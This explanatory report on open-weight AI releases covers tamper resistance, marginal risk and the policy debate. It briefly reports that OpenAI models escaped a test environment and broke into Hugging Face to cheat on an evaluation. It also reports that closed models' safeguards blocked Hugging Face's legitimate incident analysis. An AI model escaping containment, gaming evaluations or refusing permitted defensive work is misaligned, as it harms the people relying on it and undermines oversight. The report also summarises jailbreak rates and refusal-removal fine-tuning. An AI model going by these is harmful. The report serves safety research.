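OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to examine its method before release. METR reviewed an early draft with results for o4-mini, a smaller closed model, and met the researchers. OpenAI later ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR did not repeat any tests or assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI limited the review to proposals it could carry out within 14 business days.

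METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight. The difference may be the one urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. The table shows all six recommendations that METR called urgent.

| METR's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the ProtocolQA test more carefully | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance and retested every model |
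| Train on biology material closer to ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show how results change with more computation at the time of testing | Published this for one evaluation |
| Say what resources the attacker has | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Explain what would make a model High | Explained why it included ProtocolQA but gave no clear criteria |

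METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An error in that test could therefore have changed whether a model appeared to have High capability. The earlier version overstated models' abilities, so correcting it lowered the estimate of danger. The extra training material could only raise that estimate.

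The missing criteria are a more serious problem because the comparison with o3 depends on them. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had recorded them. Without this information, outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not that o3 was safely below the High threshold.

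METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on thresholds. METR says its conclusions did not change, but the deleted reference concerned the recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.

### How developers try to prevent modification

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to modify a model so that it loses its safeguards or gains a harmful ability. Developers have tried three main ways to increase it.

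*Filtering* removes documents about a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns it. *Unlearning* tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text produces scrambled activations while ordinary text produces the usual ones. In *training against modification*, a program imitates an attacker while the developer adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives. Each version of this approach has prepared models for only a narrow range of attacks.

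Casper and colleagues found that outside testers generally needed only several hundred steps of further training to undo the defences that developers add after pre-training. These defences probably hide knowledge more than they remove it, so an attacker can uncover it fairly quickly. If developers instead filter a subject out of the pre-training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model from the beginning.

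#### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering training data by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training but different data. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For others, the researchers removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology.

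The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. A milder filter used a small classifier to avoid removing harmless documents in the final phase, where it removed about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder test that scored each possible answer separately, without letting the model compare them.

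On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defences, including circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models, which matters to businesses that adapt models for their own work.

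The experiment also found several weaknesses:

- The filtered models could use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.
- Attacks on the models' activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, though not on the harder one. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.
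- Training on deliberately false biology did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to make toxic. They reason that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and those facts come from a small share of its training documents, while being rude or agreeing to a harmful request needs no such facts. If they are right, filtering could limit what a model knows about pathogens but could not replace refusal training. Hacking is harder to filter for because attackers and defenders use the same programming knowledge.

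The models were small and less capable than others of their size, had not been trained as chatbots, and answered only short questions. The study is good evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but weaker evidence that a filtered model the size of Kimi K3 could not help with a biological attack.

#### Why halving the data had no visible effect

OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data by cutting several datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which does about as well on general tests but was trained without this reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals too and expected it to do better in biology, but the two models performed about equally well.

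The simplest explanation for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is the amount of relevant data left. If 100 documents explain a fact and a developer removes half, the model can still learn it from the other 50. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted losing many harmless ones.

The two studies also made different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues changed only the training data, so they could attribute the result to the filter. OpenAI compared two models that may have differed in many other ways, so another advantage of gpt-oss could have cancelled out the effect of the missing data.

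Model size and the choice of tests may also have mattered. A large reasoning model can work out some things that a small model has to remember, and OpenAI's tests required more of this reasoning than questions about isolated facts do. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

Casper and colleagues treat the gpt-oss result as a case of ineffective filtering and infer that the success of filtering may depend on the details. That inference is sound, but calling the filtering ineffective goes slightly too far. Wallace and colleagues showed that halving some datasets had no visible effect. OpenAI also used a separate filter to remove hazardous biosecurity material, and they do not report a comparison with and without it, so their results leave open how well that filter worked.

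### What it costs to undo a safeguard

Enough fine-tuning can undo any known safeguard, so a useful test measures how much is needed. Different researchers report this in training steps, tokens, computing power or effort, and Casper and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure.

Measuring a defence by the number of training steps it withstands can make it look stronger than it is. The 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Casper and colleagues say that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Someone who has the equipment and knowledge to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more for very little money.

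O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the greater obstacle. The questions and documents they used had cost their original creators more than $200,000, and covered only harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Collecting real material might be even harder. But nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need, so it is difficult to estimate how much protection this obstacle provides.

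One skilled group can also pay to modify a model that many others then use. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of a model developer. If a professional team spent $200,000 removing a safeguard and 10,000 people downloaded the result, the cost would be $20 per person, and most of those people would need no special skill. A developer should therefore compare the cost of modification with the resources of the most capable group likely to publish its work.

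### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Closed models that customers can fine-tune share part of this problem, because harmful training data may look innocent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested whether an AI agent could detect harmful fine-tuning. The agent examined the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The test used eight kinds of attack from earlier research and five harmless fine-tuned models, all made through OpenAI's service. The agent caught 56.2% of the harmful cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

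Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be high. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 6 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 19 would be correct. A developer could have staff review the flagged jobs, but the agent would still miss four or five malicious ones.

The developer's system-level safeguards could still stop some of what the agent misses. Data filtering has a weakness, since a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge supplied to it, but the developer of a closed model can make use of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could train a model without dangerous knowledge, then give only trusted customers access to a database that supplies it.

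### Worst-case tests since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests from before its release. They include such tests in an agenda of 16 unsolved technical problems, ten of which concern resisting or testing modification. The agenda covers five stages in the life of a model:

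| Stage | One of the open questions |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Could a model learn dangerous abilities from data that a filter considers harmless? |
| Unlearning and tamper-resistant training | Can a safeguard that survives modification stop a model from using dangerous text that someone supplies? |
| Testing modified models | Which attacks does a tester have to try, and which add nothing? |
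| Staged release | If the developer keeps part of a model private, how easily could an attacker reconstruct it? |
| Tracing models after release | Which model is this, and how has someone changed it? |

The developer of Apertus 1.5 has since published its tests of versions of the model with refusals removed. It did not report training the model to be better at making weapons, so the tests measured what the model could already do without refusals, but not what abilities an attacker might add with further training.

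Z.ai's position is less clear. Neither TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) nor the framework that Z.ai co-wrote mentions malicious fine-tuning among the safety tests that delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. But in the framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also recommend repeating the affected tests after any important change in training data, training methods, design or tools, which would probably include GLM-5.3's new post-training.

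## What a release adds to existing risk

A worst-case test estimates how much harm a modified model could help someone do. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights also needs to know what attackers could do without them. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and tools.

### Capability, absolute risk and marginal risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a threat, whatever tools the attackers use. Marginal risk is a difference:

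marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks on hospitals each year and 10% succeed. After a developer publishes a model, 12% succeed. The absolute risk is now 120 successful attacks a year, of which 20 are the marginal risk of the release.

A model can add risk even if it is no better than the tools attackers already have. If it is cheaper, attackers might make 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000. At the same 10% success rate, successful attacks would double from 100 to 200. A test that measures success per attempt would miss this increase. UK AISI found large price differences between some open-weight and closed models, which makes this a realistic concern.

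Marginal risk can also be negative, if defenders gain more from a release than attackers do. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* That is reasonable if he means that publishing a given model's weights removes some of the developer's controls over it. But whether a release increases total harm is an empirical question.

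### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a six-step framework. It applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and found most of them incomplete. The table lists the steps, with GLM-5.3 and attacks on web browsers as an example.

| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | A criminal group that can rent processors wants to break into computers through a browser |
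| Existing risk | How much of this happens already? | Skilled people write browser exploits without AI, and some attackers use closed models |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Security updates, isolation of web pages from the rest of the computer, and monitoring |
| Evidence of added risk | What can attackers do with the model that they could not do before? | GLM-5.3 writes complete exploits that earlier open-weight models failed to write |
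| Ease of defending | Can defenders adapt, and how quickly? | They can use the same model to find flaws, but people still have to install the updates |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | Results on a benchmark may not carry over to well-defended targets |

The second and third steps are easy to skip because they have little to do with the model, but without them a study can show only that a model is capable. For example, a test in which a model writes convincing fraudulent emails reveals little about marginal risk if criminals already write convincing ones and spam filters stop most of them.

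The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, made early official use of the concept in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report considered the risks and benefits of open weights relative to closed models and other existing technology. The NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restricting open weights at that time, or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The report predates o1 and R1, so its assessment of the evidence does not cover reasoning models.

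### How the baseline changes the verdict

The baseline is what people could do if the developer did not publish the model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, looks quite different against three common choices:

| Baseline | What GLM-5.2 adds for an attacker |
|---|---|
| Web searches and ordinary hacking tools | A great deal, because the model can carry out much of the work itself |
| Open-weight models already available | Some improvement, since CAISI judged that it was probably the best of them at hacking |
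| Closed models behind filters | Less skill than the strongest closed models offer, but no filters, account bans or records kept by the developer |

The web is a sensible baseline for the first model that can do something new. It soon overstates the risk that later releases add, because it counts everything that earlier models could already do. Comparing a release with existing open-weight models avoids this, but only if the tester gives the older models equally good tools and removes their refusals too.

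How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models estimated where a person lived from a week of their anonymised Twitter posts. The median error was 31.0 kilometres for GLM-5.2, 26.4 for Kimi K3 and 20.1 for Claude Mythos Preview. Always guessing New York gave an error of 727 kilometres.

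Kimi K3 looks alarming compared with a blind guess, but only slightly better than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. A human investigator with a search engine would be a better baseline than a blind guess, but Anthropic did not report one for this test. The absolute risk may still be serious. Anthropic argues that easy analysis threatens people who until now were safe mainly because finding them took too much work.

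#### Closed models as the baseline

A closed model's contribution to existing risk depends on how much help attackers can get past its safeguards. Suppose a closed model can solve 80 of 100 attack tasks, but its safeguards let through only one request in ten, so attackers get help with about 8 tasks. Releasing an open-weight model that solves 60 and refuses none would then add about 52. A tester who compared the two models with safeguards off would see 60 against 80 and wrongly conclude that the release added nothing. That conclusion would be correct if attackers had a jailbreak that let nine requests in ten through, because the closed model would already help with about 72 tasks.

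Attackers sometimes get past these safeguards, but nobody knows how often. In June 2026 the US government blocked distribution of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it received reports of a jailbreak for hacking tasks, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026.

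Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that attackers who use closed models leave evidence, because the provider logs their requests and an investigation can later reveal their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this has deterred many of them, and that GLM-5.2 let them avoid the logging because it was the first open-weight model widely seen as good at long agent tasks. If so, an open-weight model could greatly increase risk even if it is worse than the closed ones. But Saxe gives no figures for how many attackers the logging deterred, and the cases in Anthropic's report show that it did not deter everyone.

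The choice of test can also change the conclusion. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports results from the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos at finding certain vulnerabilities. CAISI, which used several benchmarks, found GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be right, because finding a vulnerability is only part of an attack.

#### What would happen without the release

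Setting a baseline also means predicting what people would do if the developer kept the weights private. They might give up, use a closed model or download an open-weight model from another country. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions push people towards unmonitored tools unless they have a supervised alternative. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

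The fact that some office workers break company rules is a good reason not to assume that blocked demand disappears. But these workers are not a good guide to criminals, who may need much more capable models. If no comparable model is available anywhere, attackers who can't get the new one have to use a worse one, at least for a few months.

### How small additions accumulate

Marginal risk has an awkward property when developers keep releasing models. Imagine a rule that allows any release that raises the success rate of attacks by less than 5 percentage points over what existing models make possible. Attacks succeed 10% of the time at the start, and each of eight releases adds 3 points:

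| Releases so far | Success rate (%) | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 22 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | 34 | 3 | 24 |

Each of the eight releases passes, but together they add 24 points and more than triple the success rate, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If *r*₀ is the starting rate and *r*₈ is the rate after eight releases, the separate additions sum to *r*₈ − *r*₀, however developers divide the increase among releases.

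A company with a dangerous model could also exploit the rule by waiting until a rival published something nearly as good, then arguing that its own release added little. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little in biology rested partly on the open-weight models already available, and gpt-oss then became another model that later developers could cite. Every finding in a long series of this kind, including OpenAI's, could be correct while the total risk kept rising.

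One reply is to fix the baseline, for instance at the success rate before the first release. The second release would then exceed the same 5-point limit, because the total increase would be 6 points. But once the weights of all eight models are public, a ninth model that is no better than the eighth adds nothing, yet a fixed baseline would attribute all 24 points to it. Blocking it would deprive people of its benefits without making anyone safer.

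An absolute ceiling has a similar drawback. If attacks were allowed to succeed at most 20% of the time, the fourth release would fail at 22%, and so would every later release until the rate fell, even those that added no risk. Applying the ceiling would also require estimating how often attacks succeed in the real world, which is much harder than comparing two models on a benchmark. And the ceiling would have little effect if a developer not subject to it published the fourth model anyway.

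Defenders may also improve between releases. If better security cut the success rate by 3 points after each release, the rate would return to 10% every time and the increases would not accumulate. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step allows for this, but anyone applying it has to check that defenders have kept up. If they only assumed so, they would approve the same eight releases.

The most practical approach is probably to report how a release compares with both the best open-weight model already available and what was available on a fixed date a year or two earlier. The first comparison is better for judging what a single developer's decision would change. The second would alert governments and defenders to growth in the total risk, even if no single release caused most of it.

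### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic published the most detailed public case that an open-weight release has added risk. In that report, dated 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues concluded that the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company was also considering a stock-market listing.

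Fairly strong evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 added some capability beyond that of the other open-weight models available in August. Kumari reports that it took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks on an internal Anthropic benchmark. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 100, and Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did too. Four successes in 100 could be luck, but GLM-5.3 also wrote complete exploits on ExploitBench, which Kimi K3 had failed to do when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

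Anthropic also had researchers work with the models. In one case, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit, which took less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day. If someone visited a malicious web page, the exploit could read any file on their computer. Another researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into an exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

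These results are impressive, but they cover only the cost and effort of working with the model. Estimating marginal risk would also require knowing how long the same researchers would have taken with Kimi K3, with a closed model, or without any model. They were also trained in security, and someone without that training might not have recognised a promising flaw or known what to ask for next.

The safeguard tests used simulated requests for malicious hacking. GLM-5.3 refused a direct request, but it engaged 64% of the time when the researchers presented the work as an authorised security exercise and 92% when they tampered with its reasoning. A version modified to remove refusals engaged every time. Kumari reports that the modification cut refusals from more than 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, with little loss of general scientific ability. Tom's Hardware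 gives a refusal rate of 6% after modification, which could be an average over all three sets. Other developers published modified versions within days of the model's release.

None of these techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Like CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, this comparison is fair for judging misuse but is weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model. The 64% to 100% range shows how easily people can get GLM-5.3 to engage with a request, but the exploit results are a better guide to how often it completes an attack.

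### Recorded attacks with open-weight models

Fasano and colleagues tested what attackers could do but did not observe real attacks. There is little public evidence of real attacks with open-weight models. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found "open-source AI agents" behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the phrase alone does not establish that the attackers used an open-weight one.

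A clearer case is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025. It used an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write commands for infected computers. The attackers used a hosted copy of the model, so they did not have the privacy that Saxe worries about. The case shows that attackers have used open-weight models, but not that the model let them do anything they could not have done by writing the commands themselves.

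Anthropic's threat report defines *uplift* as the extra harm an attacker causes with AI compared to without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An attacker who breaks into ten companies in the time it used to take to break into one gains a lot, even without any new technique. Anthropic thinks this kind of gain across all stages of an attack is a bigger danger than AI-written exploits. If so, exploit benchmarks measure only part of the risk a release adds.

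### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model was in response to an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the models were looking for information to help them cheat in an evaluation, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

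Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it. Its staff began analysing the logs with closed models, which meant sending the models many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Mint, citing CNBC, names Claude Fable 5 as one of the models Hugging Face tried.

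Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning, told CNBC that GLM-5.2 helped the company contain the attack very quickly. He also said the closed models had been slower and more expensive.

The benefits of a release should also be compared with what people could have done without it. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have tried an older open-weight model, done more of the work by hand or asked the closed developers for special access. OpenAI brought the company into its trusted-access programme only afterwards, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. GLM-5.2 therefore mostly saved time, which matters a lot while an intruder is still inside a network. Hugging Face has a business interest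 in showing that open-weight models are useful, because it runs the largest site for sharing them. But its account of why the closed models failed is specific, and CNA reports that Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model and that GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block such work.

Defenders can also benefit from closed models if the developer trusts them with access. Through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open weights help defenders who have not arranged such access in advance, but it does not show how many defenders are in that position.

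### Who can run the largest models

A large model can be free to download but still cost money to run. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor per hour, eight would cost $576 a day. A criminal group could afford that for a few weeks, but a teenager probably couldn't.

Tom's Hardware similarly argues that a modified copy of GLM-5.3 would need an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. This limits how many people can run a copy privately, but others might still be able to use one. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to unrestricted models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Customers would then need only enough money for their requests.

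Such a service would expose its users to some of the same risks as a closed one. Its operator could keep records that the police could seize. Legitimate hosting companies may monitor their customers too. A reader of Saxe's essay suggested that attackers had not taken up DeepSeek V4 in large numbers because it was hard to run privately and risky to use through a host. This is a guess, but it fits the small number of recorded cases.

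Smaller models avoid most of these costs. GLM-5.3-Flash can already combine known flaws into an exploit, and Gomes notes that people now run compressed versions of some models on ordinary computers. But models that fit on home computers are less capable than the best open-weight ones, so a release may add a lot to what a government or well-funded gang can do and very little to what someone with a laptop can do. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore specify which attackers it covers.

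### Why harm from downloaded models is hard to count

Anthropic could describe months of misuse because its customers' requests pass through its own systems. Nobody has equivalent records for a model that runs on an attacker's machines. Victims usually see the result of an attack, such as a fraudulent email or a stolen database, and can rarely tell from it whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

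Counts of known incidents are therefore a poor way to compare open-weight and closed models. Suppose closed developers detect half of all misuse of their models, while investigators identify one in 50 cases involving downloaded models. If the public record contained 50 cases for closed models and one for downloaded models, the true numbers would be 100 and 50. If investigators identified only one in 500 cases, the true number for downloaded models would be 500, five times the figure for closed models.

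Modified copies make tracing harder still. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of others. Even an investigator who finds a model on a seized computer may struggle to identify its origin, and would still have to judge whether the attacker could have carried out the attack without it.

Defensive benefits are just as easy to miss. Hugging Face published its experience, but most companies have little reason to announce that they found a flaw before anyone exploited it. The few recorded attacks and the single well-known defence are not enough evidence to establish whether open-weight models have so far helped attackers or defenders more.

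## Arguments over releasing capable reasoning models

Because there are few recorded attacks and defences, both sides of the debate over releasing capable models argue from tests and forecasts. They also disagree about which side should have to prove its case first.

The dispute intensified in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies accused of distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Anthropic did not sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, and Amodei replied on the Anthropic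 website that the company had never advocated one.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. The signatories accept that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. Both want targeted measures against improper distillation rather than a ban on open weights.

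The signatories and Amodei differ mainly over the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. A government that waits for demonstrated harm can act only after attackers have the weights, but acting on test results may hold back a model that would have done little damage.

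### The case for withholding

The argument for keeping a model's weights private has four premises:

1. The model would give attackers substantial help in causing severe harm.
2. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't undo the release.
3. Withholding the weights keeps the capability from attackers long enough for defenders to prepare.
4. Research, defence and competition lose less than the public gains in safety.

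The first two concern the danger of release, and the last two concern whether withholding would help enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Someone can accept the danger and still favour release, as the signatories do.

#### Does the model enable severe harm?

Whether open-weight models pose a serious hacking threat has to be argued model by model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. That was a fair objection for Kimi K3, but it soon no longer applied to the best open-weight model, because GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", though this was a forecast rather than evidence of harm.

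Amodei's main example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, for which he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. He presents this as a possibility to test before release, and the published tests of gpt-oss don't establish that open-weight models can do it. But a developer can't dismiss the risk just because it is unlikely, since a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh a large chance of ordinary cybercrime.

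#### Is the loss of control decisive?

Few participants dispute that people can modify downloaded weights. A better objection to restricting downloads is that closed models have the same weakness. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying vulnerability.

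Toh and Jain (2026) reply in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the provider of a closed model can detect such an attack and revoke access. The tests of auditing agents showed that detection is unreliable, but the ability to revoke access does distinguish closed models from open-weight ones.

The developer of an open-weight model can't revoke copies but may be able to slow their spread. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests stopping downloads and replacing a harmful model with a safer version, so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. Businesses that want good support and the latest features might switch, but an attacker who prefers the old model because it is dangerous has no reason to.

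#### Does withholding buy enough time?

The *adaptation period* is the time from when a capability first exists until attackers can use it without the developer's controls. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as such a period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. The lag is currently only a few months.

Its value depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every eight weeks. The share still vulnerable after *t* weeks is then:

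share still vulnerable = (1/2)^(*t*/8)

After 17 weeks (about four months), 23% of the systems would still be vulnerable, and after 30 weeks (about seven months), 7% would be. If defenders took a year to fix half the systems, most would still be vulnerable when the window closed.

A developer's decision to wait extends the window only if nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model first:

time gained = the shorter of the developer's delay and the wait for an equivalent release

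If one company holds back its weights for 26 weeks and a rival publishes a comparable model after six, the delay gives defenders only six extra weeks. This is the main weakness of unilateral restraint, and it explains why the argument for withholding weights is stronger for a model well ahead of other open-weight models than for one that matches them.

Defenders also have to be able to use the time. Large technology companies may get early access to a closed model, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may not. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Closed developers could answer this argument by giving more defenders access. If they don't, the premise that defenders can use the time is much weaker.

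A delay of a few months may achieve little for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing a software update, which can take minutes. If Amodei is right about the imbalance, the case for withholding dangerous biological knowledge indefinitely, or never training it into the model, is stronger than the case for a short delay.

#### Is the loss small enough?

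Withholding a model's weights has drawbacks even when it makes attacks harder. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights that users can host models privately, adapt them and keep them permanently. It also needs open-weight models for some of its research on model internals.

One reply is that controlled access preserves many of these benefits. Toh and Jain cite *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, in which Seger and colleagues recommended staged or gated access to the most capable models instead of unrestricted release. Toh and Jain themselves would leave small educational models open, allow open or gated weights for many research models, and keep only the most capable models' weights private.

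Controlled access replaces open weights better for some uses than for others. A researcher can study a model's activations on the developer's machines, if the developer permits it. A hospital that can't send records outside its network needs its own copy of the model. Access that a developer or government can suspend doesn't give a customer in another country the independence that open weights do. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a few clearly dangerous models whose developers offer outsiders serious access, and least plausible as a reason to restrict open weights in general.

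### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights mainly argue that independent scrutiny makes models safer, that release spreads power more widely, that defenders need access, and that restraint in one country only moves users to another country's models.

#### Scrutiny

Microsoft and the other signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where transparency can give better security than secrecy. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

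There is good evidence for part of this claim. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are by studying open weights. For example, they found that removing a single direction from a model's activations could disable refusals, and that much of the safety training affected only the first few tokens of an answer. Thinking Machines, an American company, publishes its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

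The comparison with software does not extend to fixing flaws. A programmer can usually find a flaw in the code, correct it and distribute an update that protects the people who install it. Nobody can yet repair a model's behaviour so precisely, and attackers can keep the old weights. Researchers may therefore learn more from open weights about why safeguards fail without being able to fix them in copies already downloaded. Amodei is right to dispute that open weights *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop.

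#### Dispersed power

The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave important technology with a handful of companies. Open weights reduce this dependence immediately, because a business can switch hosting companies or run the model itself.

Open-weight releases do less to spread the ability to train new models. Gomes cites figures showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with graphics processors, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters. For many countries, downloading and adapting a model is therefore the only realistic way to have one they control. But they still rely on a company such as Z.ai or Meta to publish the next one, and such companies can change their minds, as Meta already has.

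Amodei's primary concern is that an authoritarian government could build models stronger than American ones and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes those models, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. This supports his proposed controls on chips, but it doesn't count against open weights.

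#### Access for defenders

The signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because closed models refused to analyse the attack on the company and it used GLM-5.2 instead. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, treats the incident as evidence against confining advanced models to closed platforms.

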